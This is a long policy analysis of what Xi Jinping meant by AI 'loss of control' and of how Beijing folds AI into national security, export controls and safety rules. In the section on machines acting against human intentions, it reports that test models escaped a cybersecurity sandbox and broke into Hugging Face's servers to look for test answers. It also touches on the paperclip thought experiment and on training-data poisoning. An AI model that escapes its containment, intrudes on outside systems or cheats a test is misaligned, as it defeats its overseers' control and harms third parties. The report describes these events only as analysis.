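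The last clause, which takes up one of the passage's four sentences after the heading, shifts from what AI might do to what other governments are doing in the name of security. By putting this complaint here rather than elsewhere in the speech, Xi treated American-style restrictions on AI as a safety problem in their own right, or at least as something to discuss under the same heading.

Xi encouraged open source and wider use of AI in the first of his observations, before he discussed risk. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina, took this as a sign that Beijing was not ready to give up open-source models despite the dangers of releasing more powerful ones. She also expected tighter regulation within China, with more testing of models before release.

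The translation makes Xi sound slightly more cautious than he was. In the Chinese, China gives development and security equal weight (坚持发展和安全并重), which the translators rendered as "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". They also translated the 2018 formula as "safe, secure and controllable", using both English words for anquan and omitting "reliable". In the same sentence, Xi compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, which is the same argument Ding made about brakes.

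### Was it Xi's first mention of AI loss of control?

The Chinese text of the Shanghai speech uses 失控 ("loss of control") once, near the end and well away from the passage on risk. In the official English version, Xi calls on the world to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

The English translation loses the logic of the original, which uses a pair of words meaning "the more … the more" (越是……越要). A closer translation would be that the faster AI technology advances, the more firmly people must hold to the right direction, the more precisely they must judge how far regulation should go, and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control. In Chinese, Xi links the danger to the speed of progress, but he does not conclude, as some Western safety advocates would, that progress should slow down.

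Arcesati called this Xi's "first known mention of loss of control risks specific to AI". She knew he had warned the Politburo in January, but took that warning to be about future technologies in general. Xi's two published January speeches support her reading, since neither applies 失控 to AI by name.

The New York Times credited Xi with a sentence on 失控 (loss of control) that Xinhua's feature of 24 January did not attribute to anyone. If the Times is right, his first mention dates to 20 January, although the sentence covers other frontier technologies as well as AI. "First known mention" is therefore accurate if it means the first in Xi's own published words. "First mention" would be a much stronger claim and probably wrong, since Xi may well have said something similar at the Party School.

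The Shanghai speech also adds a little to the evidence about January. Near the beginning, Xi recalls the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Xinhua had quoted him making the same comparison on 20 January, and Qiushi's editors then cut it. Xi used it again in July before an international audience, so the editors can't have cut it because the Party had turned against the comparison. The feature and the Shanghai speech both begin with those three inventions and later discuss loss of control. Speechwriters reuse material, so the overlap makes it somewhat more likely that the reporters' sentence reflected something Xi had said. The argument is weak, because the writers in July could just as easily have taken 失控 from the speech of 30 January.

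The official summaries of the Shanghai speech left out its sentence about loss of control, as readers could confirm in July by comparing them with the full text. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) is a detailed readout that keeps most of the passage on risk, but it omits that sentence and the "trusted tool" clause. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) keeps "always under human control" and drops everything else about the dangers of AI itself. The January readouts may have left out a similar reference, so its absence from them is poor evidence about what Xi told the officials. Summarizing doesn't explain, however, why the phrase is also missing from Qiushi's much fuller text of the 20 January speech.

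State media promoted a different line. State television put "ensure AI is always under human control" in the headline of its video, and the chair's statement repeats those words but not 失控. That made human control the obvious phrase for officials to copy into their own speeches.

The chair's statement is also more specific than Xi was. It warns that advances in frontier AI could threaten finance, power, communications and transport through their effects on cybersecurity, and it asks leading AI companies to add "necessary guardrails" (必要护栏) to their large models. Xi's name is not on the statement, but China hosted the conference and Xinhua released the text, so the dangers of the most capable models were clearly no longer too delicate for an official document.

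Arcesati also pointed out that, until Shanghai, Xi had made his most detailed remarks on AI at Politburo sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries. The April 2025 session is the first place to look for an earlier mention of loss of control, because Xi gave a speech there on supervising AI and the public saw only two sentences about risk. So the Shanghai speech may be the first time Xi talked about AI loss of control, or only the first time he did so in a speech about AI that the Party published in full.

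Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw a broader change in Xi's position. She wrote in DigiChina that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI or mention it briefly along with other governance topics, but that Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai. She linked this to the progress of Chinese models. Beijing could treat the safety of the most advanced systems as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but as they approached the frontier, it had more reason to take the problem seriously and more to gain abroad from being seen to do so.

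Lu is right about the order of the Shanghai speech, where risk comes second of four. But Xi was speaking to a meeting on AI governance, attended by foreign leaders who would expect to hear about it. He left the dangers to the last of five points when he spoke to the Politburo about future industries in January, and to the last of six when he spoke to Chinese scientists nine days before Shanghai.

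## What could "out of control" mean?

Xi does not explain in any of the published texts who might lose control of AI, or how. The only known Chinese source for the January warning, Xinhua's feature of 24 January, is no more precise. Its reporters wrote that frontier technologies, if improperly applied, would cause false information and data theft, "and even" a risk of technology getting out of control (失控).

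The phrase could mean at least four things, and a government would respond differently to each.

| The fear | Who or what is out of control | What a worried government would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts against human intentions | The AI system | Test models for dangerous behaviour, limit what AI agents may do, prepare for emergencies |
| AI upsets social order or the Party's authority | Public opinion, users, the labour market | Censor output, restrict companion chatbots, protect jobs |
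| Everyone rushes to invest in AI | Local officials and companies | Stop duplicate projects, tighten funding |
| China depends on foreign technology | The supply of chips and software | Pay for domestic replacements |

### Machines that act against human intentions

Xi may have meant what AI safety researchers usually mean by loss of control. The best evidence from January is that he listed technology getting out of control separately from ethical failures and data abuse when he told the Politburo on 30 January to prepare for all three. 失控 ("out of control") therefore presumably meant something other than unethical conduct or misuse of data. He also wanted monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which make sense if an AI system might do something nobody expected, but make just as much sense for an accident in fusion or biomanufacturing, which the speech also covered.

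The Xinhua feature fits less well, because the reporters gave improper application as the cause. That seems to exclude a system that acts against careful operators, but not one that somebody has trusted with too much, such as an AI agent with free access to a company's network that does things there its owner never wanted.

On 24 July the website of the Party journal Qiushi carried a commentary, signed Zhong Yan, that described loss of control in this way. Its title asks who will take the blame if AI gets out of control. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from a cybersecurity test. Researchers had relaxed the models' safety limits to see how complex an attack they could carry out, but had blocked direct access to the internet. The models found a flaw in the barrier, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might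 hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

Zhong then described the alignment problem without using the term. He drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the Earth without any malice. Zhong concluded that an AI can act dangerously even if everything it says is safe, because it can combine thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. The commentary cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely, and Yann LeCun's reply that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong leaned towards Hinton, writing that more and more people regard the risk as real.

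The commentary is good evidence of what 失控 could mean in official media by late July, but weak evidence of what it meant in January. Zhong was reacting to an event that happened after Xi's January warning, and used it to criticise lax American oversight. Zhong also quoted much of Xi's advice on risk from the Shanghai speech, but left out the sentence about loss of control.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, warned at a forum during the Shanghai conference that AI that does the wrong thing is more dangerous than AI that says the wrong thing, according to Lü Qian (2026) in *学者论道AI浪潮*. He called people's ability to steer more powerful AI the biggest challenge in its development. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended some of the conference's smaller sessions, wrote in DigiChina that participants were asking whether AI agents should have legal status and whether humanoid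 robots should carry ID cards. Those questions also concern machines that act, but they are more about who is responsible for the machines than about how to give them the right goals.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS doubts that China's leaders have begun to consider that second problem. She thinks 失控 in the Shanghai speech probably does refer to AI systems misbehaving. But she finds no clear sign, there or in other policy signals, that the leaders are worried about alignment as the international safety community understands it. Western debates in particular focus on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and whether humanity would survive it. She cites the reported discussion of restricting foreign access to Chinese open-source models as an ambiguous signal. Beijing might want restrictions because it fears what the models could do, or because it doesn't want to give away Chinese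 know-how.

The rules in force in January are another reason to doubt that Xi meant a rogue machine. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times (in the article reprinted by The Star) that California requires companies to plan for an AI system exceeding human control, while China's rules concentrate more on information and data. Rules often lag behind what leaders fear, so this is only moderate evidence.

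Some Party writers reject the idea of rogue AI. In a June article in Red Flag Manuscript, a journal of the Qiushi group, Yang Jianlei described AI as a tool without consciousness or moral responsibility. Yang listed panic about machines replacing people among the popular confusions that could lead to "strategic misjudgement". But a machine doesn't need a mind to escape control. Zhong says the models that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to finish their task.

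### Social order and the Party's authority

The New York Times reporters understood the warning politically. They wrote that the leadership is counting on AI for growth over the next decade, but cannot let it disturb social stability or the Party's hold on power. They compared AI to the internet, which once seemed to threaten the Party's survival until Beijing contained it with censorship and control over the largest companies. As evidence, they described the rules for Chinese AI companies, including a December 2025 draft meant to stop people becoming dependent on companion chatbots, which would bar companies from designing the chatbots with the aim of "replacing social interaction".

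This is a good account of how Beijing has treated AI in practice, but it is less certain as an interpretation of Xi's word, because the censorship rules are older than his warning and would exist without it.

The texts offer some support for this reading. The Xinhua feature lists false information first among the harms. In the Qiushi version of the 20 January speech, Xi turns to security straight after a paragraph on governing society, and ends by telling officials to protect national security and social stability. If the reporters combined that passage with his remarks on AI, the security they had in mind was partly about public order.

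Miao Wei, a former minister of industry and information technology, gave a fuller list of such dangers in People's Daily on 11 March. He wrote that AI risks had spread from visible ones, such as data leaks and algorithmic discrimination, to hidden ones, such as "value infiltration", deepfakes and "cognitive manipulation" (translated in Tracking People's Daily, *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance*, 2026). These three hidden risks concern what people see and believe, and a chatbot could cause them while working as its makers intended.

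### Jobs

Unemployment could also threaten social order, but in January officials sounded relaxed about it. The day after Xi's speech, reporters asked Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, how to manage the spread of AI in manufacturing. Trivium China's *China is torn on the AI unemployment question* (2026) reports that he answered confidently, and notes that Chinese policymakers seemed to have different worries about AI and employment than Western policymakers did.

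Miao was just as calm in March. He wrote that AI had not yet displaced workers on a large scale, and he expected it to affect jobs as earlier technologies had. Cars had put coachmen out of work but created jobs for drivers, and shipping containers had reduced the need for dock porters but raised demand for people to load and unload them. He recommended retraining, a better safety net for workers in new kinds of employment, and more leave. The newsletter's author thought he was too optimistic, since AI threatens more than just dirty and dangerous jobs.

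A more protective approach was visible by the summer. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, visited China in June and wrote in the New York Times that its technology executives were far more cautious than Silicon Valley about how fast AI should develop. The philosopher Tong Shijun, who discussed Schmidt's article in the business outlet Yicai, repeated his examples of Chinese caution:

- In April, a court ruled that companies could not dismiss staff on the grounds that AI was replacing them.
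- Officials stopped issuing new licences for self-driving vehicles after robotaxis caused a traffic jam in Wuhan the same month.
- A June plan for employment called for AI to support employment policy and job services.
- Rules restricting AI companions for minors took effect in July.

The employment plan is a poor example of caution, because it is about using AI. The court ruling is a better one, though a single judgment isn't a national policy. Schmidt wrote that Chinese policymakers were trying to encourage growth while keeping society stable, which is close to how the New York Times reporters had understood Xi's warning.

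Party theory also has a hopeful account of machines doing people's work. Zhou Guoping, a philosopher, argued in Qiushi in November that if AI replaced most labour, it would help create the conditions for what Marx called the realm of freedom, in which people work mainly to develop and enjoy their abilities. Leaders who accept this still have to find incomes for the unemployed, but they have less reason to see automation itself as a loss of control.

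None of these officials and scholars uses 失控 to mean unemployment. An article on AI legislation in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century lists job losses among people's present worries and 失控 among more distant ones. So the social-order reading explains the reference to false information in Xinhua's sentence well, but it explains the use of 失控 at the end poorly.

### An investment rush

Tom's Hardware read Xi's advice against rushing in as a warning about AI spending. He was worried about waste at the time. A few weeks earlier, Fortune's *Xi touts China's AI chip wins in triumphant New Year's speech* (2025) had mentioned his recent call to crack down on "reckless" projects. On 20 January he told officials to compare costs with returns before building infrastructure, and not to build so far ahead of need that they wasted money. He complained that some local plans followed fashion blindly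 and that each level of government piled extra targets on the one below.

After the startup DeepSeek released its popular model in late 2024, local governments hurried to announce that they were using AI in settings from hospital wards to factory floors, according to The Star's reprint. Lü reports that Gong Ke saw signs of a bubble in the industry and at some companies, but not in the technology itself.

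But Xi had already used many blunt terms for overinvestment, and 失控 ("out of control") was not one of them. The structure of his 30 January speech also makes it unlikely that he meant overinvestment. He tells local governments not to burn money on copycat projects in the first of his five points, and mentions technology getting out of control only in the fifth. If both phrases referred to overinvestment, he would have raised the same problem twice and proposed unrelated solutions, since an early-warning system for dangerous technology would not stop a city from building a data centre it doesn't need.

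### Dependence on foreign technology

Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean a preference for domestic technology. Dependence on foreign suppliers was a common worry in the first half of 2026. The news site OODA Loop headed its brief on Xi's January speech with a line about China's tightening focus on domestic technology. Yang Jianlei wrote that other countries still had leverage over China's supply of high-end training chips, and that foreign companies led the main software frameworks for building AI. Miao complained that Nvidia and other American companies controlled the upstream part of the industry.

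For foreign dependence, however, Yang uses 受制于人, "under others' control", and Xi uses 卡脖子, "a stranglehold", rather than 失控. 失控 means losing control of something one previously controlled, and China never controlled Nvidia. The consequences don't fit either, since a chip shortage would slow Chinese AI down, but it is hard to see how it would lead to false information. This reading has the least support of the four, although the worry behind it is important to Chinese policy for other reasons.

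### The Qiushi essay on human judgement

On 16 July, the day before the Shanghai speech, Qiushi published an essay that takes a broader view of control, with a title that translates as "Let technology always be a human tool". It is signed Wen Ping. Sinocism, which translated the essay in full, identifies this as a pen name for commentaries. An essay under such a name probably carries more weight than a scholar's own article, though much less than a speech by Xi.

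Wen begins with three worries. As AI gets better at prediction, people may stop judging for themselves and submit to its output. As it becomes more efficient, human work may shrink to labelling data and tidying up processes for machines. And as it gets better at imitation, people may no longer be able to tell what is real.

Wen thinks too many people believe that algorithms can and should run business, society and even the design of institutions. Wen blames this belief on a Western habit of valuing efficiency above everything else, and responds with Marx's view that machines extend human powers and should not become a force that rules people. Wen draws the same lesson from an old Chinese distinction between the Way (道) and the implement (器). An implement is useful as long as the Way governs it, but the Way is lost if the implement replaces it.

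In the most political passage, Wen says the "deeper danger" comes when AI controls how society distributes information, resources and opportunities, and ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge its decisions. People then stop being the masters of technology and become "data nodes", and society becomes a testing ground for algorithms.

This can happen even when AI works exactly as its makers intended. For example, doctors could lose control of treatment by approving whatever a hospital's diagnostic software recommends. Wen never uses the word 失控, and the proposed remedies are correspondingly mild: clearer laws, ethical review from research through to use, accountability for companies, and teaching the public to understand AI. The essay has no plan for stopping a system that has escaped. Wen also doesn't consider what happens when the opaque algorithm belongs to the government,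 though the argument would apply equally.

Arcesati concluded that, taken at face value, the essay suggests the Party seems to be moving towards a definition of human control that includes people's judgement, their sense of themselves and their power. Xi's own language gives her some support. In Shanghai he called AI a "trusted tool", which is less odd given that an essay on keeping technology a tool had been published the day before. Wen also directly quotes Xi's remark, in his speech of 8 July, that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies is increasingly apparent, which confirms that the phrase was Xi's.

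### How Chinese scholars explain it

Several Chinese scholars move between the two ideas of control without distinguishing them. The article in Twenty-First Century explains 失控 as AI weakening human autonomy "or even" coming to dominate humanity. Wen worries about the first of these, while Hinton's concern is closer to the second. The article's author was wary of basing law on either, and argued that regulators who start from a list of fears tend to treat all AI systems alike, ignoring how much they differ in ability and use.

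Others use 支配, that article's verb for "dominate", in milder claims. Zhou wrote that AI will dominate people who cannot teach themselves, though he regards it as a machine and sees no sign that it will become conscious. Zhu Konglin told People's Daily (2026) that AI must always serve people and never dominate them. Zhu saw a technical problem, because models now make decisions by a logic that humans cannot fully predict. But Zhu located the risk in how people and AI interact, and expected social conflict if nobody set clear rules for living together. Tong would accept AI as an assistant or at most an agent, but never as a master.

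Of the scholars, Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, comes closest to the alignment problem. Writing in the Jiangsu Party journal Qunzhong in August, he asked how people can go on using a tool that is already cleverer than they are, and whether they can avoid giving up their place as rulers of the world. He worried about AI's values because it learns from human civilisation, which is still full of deception, plunder and war, and he expected those habits to show up in its thinking. Until people treat one another better, he wrote, their relations with AI will be complicated and dangerous. Alignment researchers would recognise the problem he described but probably not his solution, since he wanted people to improve themselves first and advised against simply laying down AI's path in advance.

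### Which meanings fit together

Rogue machines, social disorder and surrendered judgement can all be part of one fear, that AI shapes what happens and the people responsible can no longer correct it. The Xinhua sentence moves from careless use to false information to technology out of control, so Xi or the reporters could have had more than one of these meanings in mind. An investment rush and foreign dependence were also concerns in January, but Xi raised them in other words and in other parts of his speeches.

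The sentence as a whole seems to be about social harm, since its cause is human misuse and its main examples are lies and theft. But 失控 itself probably fits a loose version of the rogue-machine reading, because it comes last, after "even", as something worse than the harms before it. Xi again separated it from data abuse on 30 January. Neither January text describes a machine with goals of its own, and anyone who finds that there is probably reading July's commentaries back into January.

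Official media have done little to clarify what Xi meant. On 18 July state television broadcast a programme explaining the Shanghai speech. CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University, published the programme in English as *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026). The narrator repeats Xi's words about loss of control, but none of the four people interviewed explains them. When Xue Lan of Tsinghua University discussed the concerns people may have about AI, his example was that some languages and cultures might be poorly represented. The evidence from January suggests Xi was warning that badly used AI could do harm that nobody is able to stop.

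## Why does Beijing treat AI as a matter of national security?

Xi's doctrine of holistic national security covers almost every area of public life, and AI now affects most of those areas. A chatbot can repeat banned political ideas, a model can reveal secrets from its training data, and an AI agent can break into a power company's network. Chinese leaders also think weak AI would endanger the country, as would strong AI that depended on American chips. Officials can therefore cite national security both to restrict AI and to speed up its development.

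### How AI entered the doctrine

Xi set out his national security doctrine in April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that he chairs. He named eleven fields of security, and AI was not among them. By 2022 an official study guide listed twenty, ending with AI and data. The doctrine's top priority is political security, which above all means the Party's hold on power, and technology is one of several supports.

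The commission took up AI on 30 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. According to the readout, officials were to safeguard political security, raise the level of "security governance" for online data and AI (提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平), and speed up work on a national system to monitor security risks and warn of them early. The part about AI is only a few words long and doesn't specify any danger. Because the phrase also covers online data, the commission may have been as concerned about leaks and internet content as about the models.

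The monitoring system was meant to cover every kind of security risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found that AI safety had entered high-level plans for public safety by early 2025. The system Xi requested for AI that April seems to follow the same design.

In May 2025 the government published its first white paper on national security. Most of it explains and defends the doctrine, and AI is a minor subject. The Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, came out that October. In the part on national security, they list AI among the emerging fields where the state should build up its "national security capabilities" (国家安全能力), along with data, biology, space, the deep sea and low-altitude flight. But the proposals give more attention to AI as a source of growth. They call for an "AI+" campaign to spread AI through the economy, and for "extraordinary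 measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software.

### Falling behind as a threat

The formula "coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全) is supposed to reconcile these aims. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) traces it to 2014, when Xi declared that security rests on development and that a country has to be secure before it can develop.

Economic development depends on security because war, unrest or a crippling cyberattack would damage the economy. The belief that security also depends on development rests on Chinese history. A country with backward technology can't equip a modern army or refuse the demands of stronger countries, and China lost a series of wars to industrial powers in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A common Chinese saying is that those who fall behind get beaten (落后就要挨打). On this view, a widening AI gap with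 the United States would be a security threat even if every Chinese model were safe.

Chinese developers were worried about that gap in January 2026. Ten days before Xi's Party School speech, leading figures from the country's AI companies met at a closed-door forum in Beijing. Center for China Analysis' *China 5* (2026) reports that one of them described competition with the United States as a game of rich against poor, in which American companies could devote vast computing power to risky research while Chinese companies needed most of theirs to keep existing products running. Another speaker put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world within three to five years at about 20 per cent.

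If weakness in AI is dangerous, a safety rule that slows Chinese companies harms national security as well as business. Companies can use this argument against regulators without questioning the doctrine. The July 2023 rules on generative AI show the effect. Under them, the state must put equal emphasis on development and security, as Webster notes. They are also milder than the draft published that April, which would have required the output of generative AI to be true and accurate. Under the final version, providers only had to take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable.

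The formula doesn't set which aim takes priority when the two conflict. Webster writes that the government knows this can happen but insists on both. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, however, argued in a July bulletin for the Sinica Podcast that Beijing ranks stability ahead of near-term gains and cares more about the long-term development of AI than about a sprint to build the most advanced model. Her view fits the tighter regulation of 2026, but the formula would have suited a looser policy just as well, so it is more useful for understanding how officials justify their decisions than for predicting them.

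### Political stability

The Party's first concern is the information people get from AI. The 2023 rules forbid generative AI services to produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Open-weight models seem to offer a way around such rules, because no company filters a model's answers when someone runs it on a private computer.

Webster doubts that this worries Beijing much. People in China must verify their identity to get online and to use the platforms where they could reach a large audience, so the authorities could probably trace a campaign whether or not AI wrote its material. Chinese developers also train some political restrictions into the weights before release, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A dissident could run a smaller model on a laptop, but would still have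 to distribute the results. If he is right, fear of dissent explains the rules for chatbots inside China much better than it explains any limits on open-weight models.

### Data leaks and espionage

The Ministry of State Security has warned the public about AI through its account on the social media app WeChat, often with cautionary tales. In one from 2025, an employee broke the rules by processing internal files with an open-source AI tool. The computer was open to the internet by default and had no password, so someone using a foreign IP address could download sensitive material. In August 2025 the ministry warned about "data poisoning", in which someone plants false material in a model's training data. It cited research in which harmful output rose by 11.2 per cent when 0.01 per cent of the training set was false text.

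The ministry rarely names the workplaces in these stories, so outsiders can't check them, and a counter-espionage agency has an interest in making people cautious. But the leak is easy to believe, because it needed only an employee in a hurry and a bad default setting. Neither notice is about an AI system acting against its operators.

Export rules are starting to address the same fear. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and a determined user can sometimes extract them, so a company that sends a model abroad may be sending secrets with it. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on "core data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan,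 2026). Chinese law uses that term for data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests. Models trained on "important data", a lower category, would face restrictions whatever their size.

### Cyberattack

The same draft would ban exports of AI that generates and continually alters malicious code. Companies could still export AI that helps find software flaws, a skill defenders also need, but they would need a licence. A commerce ministry spokesperson said in published answers to reporters that attackers could use the banned tools against critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems. The spokesperson added that the tools could endanger China and the rest of the world if "non-state actors" obtained them.

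*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says Anthropic's Mythos models had shown Beijing how much AI could add to cyberattacks, and that Chinese companies were trying to build their own versions. An export ban makes it harder for foreign users to get Chinese tools, which they might use to attack China, but it doesn't stop Chinese companies from building them or protect China against tools developed elsewhere.

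### Military use

The draft would also ban exports of AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. An agent that plans supplies for an army would contain clues about how that army operates, even if the agent couldn't fire a weapon.

Beijing sees military AI as a threat in foreign hands but a necessity for its own armed forces. The five-year plan proposals call for the military to combine mechanisation, information technology and "intelligentisation" (智能化), the official term for using AI in war. However, China and the United States have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

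### Foreign chips and software

Chinese officials worry about depending on American chips for two reasons. Washington can cut off the supply, as it has done with the most advanced chips, and the chips could contain hidden functions that help a foreign government. The second worry became public on 31 July 2025, when the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The CAC cited technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but the concern had some basis, since members of the US Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location.

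Beijing then resisted better chips as well. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. In mid-January 2026, a few days before Xi's Party School speech, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted. It also reported that the government had told technology companies to buy the chip only when necessary. By the end of the month, Beijing had reportedly approved some purchases. In July, Schaefer still described a "hard line on NVIDIA chip imports".

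Besides worrying about backdoors, officials probably wanted to keep customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which can't improve without sales. If backdoors had been their only concern, approving any H200s would have made little sense, because a few compromised chips in an important data centre could do a lot of damage. The limits hurt AI developers who were already short of computing power. Beijing was willing to slow its own companies down now so that they would be harder to cut off later, and it could defend this under both halves of the formula.

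### Will China keep its best models at home?

Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 on restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. On 8 July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent. Nine days later, Xi told the Shanghai conference that the world should encourage open source.

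The October draft is milder than those talks suggested. The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) exempted technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so models already online can stay there. Companies that want to open-source a controlled AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, and the ministry's spokesperson said they could generally export as soon as they had filed. The controls would apply to companies that install a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad, but not to foreigners who use one through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets one program use another).

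Exporters of the listed technologies had to start registering on 16 October, before the catalogue was final. Within days, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). On 22 October a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained rights to open-source their models and license them overseas. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of models, though it was not doing so.

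In July, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS had been unsure whether Beijing worried more about alignment or about losing know-how. Each item in the draft suggests what officials feared, which partly answers that question.

| Technology in the draft | Proposed treatment | What officials probably fear |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes and alters malicious code | Ban | Misuse |
| AI that helps find software flaws | Restriction | Misuse |
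| Models trained on core data | Ban | Leaked secrets |
| Agents built for defence, infrastructure or core government work | Ban | Leaked secrets and military risk |
| Agents above a set performance level | Restriction | Misuse or lost know-how |
| Models that are very large or among the world's ten most capable | Control above set thresholds | Mostly lost know-how |
| AI chip design | Restriction | Lost know-how |

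The thresholds for large models are more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for capability. The first could be a safety measure, and California uses the same figure to decide which models its frontier AI law covers. The third makes little sense as one, because a model that can help build a weapon is still dangerous after ten better models come out, even though its design is less valuable to competitors. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

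State media openly acknowledged the commercial motive. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cited Chinese analysts who wanted to prevent an "outflow of core technologies". One, the trade scholar Cui Fan, said the export-control catalogue would help stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technologies. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) mentioned national security and the protection of core technologies together.

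The near-automatic licences for open-source releases count against both motives. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a government very worried about dangerous models would want to check each model before its release. A government determined to keep its know-how at home wouldn't publish the weights either, although they reveal less than the training methods do. Beijing probably still thinks open release is worth the risk. Schaefer called the popularity of China's open models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to bring other countries onto Chinese technology.

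The draft mostly protects know-how and secrets, with fewer but more severe rules against cyber misuse. Nothing in it suggests that officials were worried about alignment. Webster thinks cyberattacks are the risk most likely to turn Beijing against open releases. That had not happened by August, when he was writing, and he pointed to an American and British assessment that rated the offensive cyber skills of leading Chinese models well behind the frontier. A Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos would test Beijing's policy on open releases.

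The spokesperson also used 技术失控, "technology getting out of control", the phrase from Xi's speech of 30 January. Here it covers AI, biomedicine and solar power together, and it comes just before "improper proliferation" (不当扩散). Solar cells can't act on their own, so the ministry seems to have meant technology leaving the control of the people entitled to hold it. Xi may have meant the same in January, but that reading fits his speech less well, because he wanted early warning and emergency response, which are odd remedies for a leaked design. Still, by October, Chinese officials were using the vocabulary of AI safety to justify export controls. In the same statement, the ministry promised to keep AI "always under human control", as Xi had in Shanghai.

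### Who is overstretching national security?

In Shanghai, Xi objected to "overstretching" national security in AI and to placing one country's security over that of others, according to Xinhua's summary. He didn't name the United States, but his audience would have thought of its chip controls and blacklists. In June the Pentagon had added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies it says support the Chinese military, and Beijing called the list discriminatory, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for export control information. Beijing also raises the complaint outside AI and with other governments. In July Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, told visiting members of the European Parliament that China and Europe should avoid overstretching security in their dealings with each other.

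China's own concept of national security is at least as broad. A doctrine with twenty fields stretches the idea by design, and the government uses it in trade:

- In October 2025 it required companies to obtain Chinese approval to export certain goods containing even traces of some Chinese rare earths. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) applied this to chip and AI components made outside China.
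- In June 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon updated its list, Beijing banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies and barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 companies, most of them in defence.
- By August it had opened a national security investigation into some imported printers and copiers, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce development centre (2026).
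- The October 2026 draft covers twelve solar technologies as well as AI, on the grounds that solar power now has uses in space and defence.

Beijing says it controls technology exports as other countries do, but more carefully. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said all major economies control exports of such technologies to some degree, and that China had followed international practice. The spokesperson described the draft as limited and precise, said it left most AI free to export, and said it was "not aimed at any particular country". Cui added that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and South Korea all manage technology exports, and that some countries had restricted Chinese research while forcing China to hand over technology.

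The comparison is partly fair. American chip controls came first and have held back Chinese AI more than the October draft is likely to hold back AI anywhere else. The draft also treats all foreign buyers alike, apart from promising extra help to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. But China could not credibly claim that the June measures target no country, because they named American companies.

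The rare earth rule is even harder to defend. It was the first time the ministry had used its export controls to regulate trade between two foreign countries, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, and it closely resembled American rules on re-exports. China suspended it from 7 November 2025 until 10 November 2026 while negotiating with the United States, according to Pillsbury. A rule that Beijing could suspend as part of a trade truce was at least partly a bargaining tool, and Xi objected in Shanghai to using national security in this way.

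## What must Chinese AI companies do about safety?

Before a Chinese company can offer a chatbot to the public, it must test the chatbot and file details with the government. Most of the tests check whether the chatbot's answers attack the Party, discriminate, defame someone or give away private data. The authorities have also written about AI that escapes human control or helps terrorists obtain weapons, but mainly in guidance that companies do not have to follow.

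### Which rules are binding?

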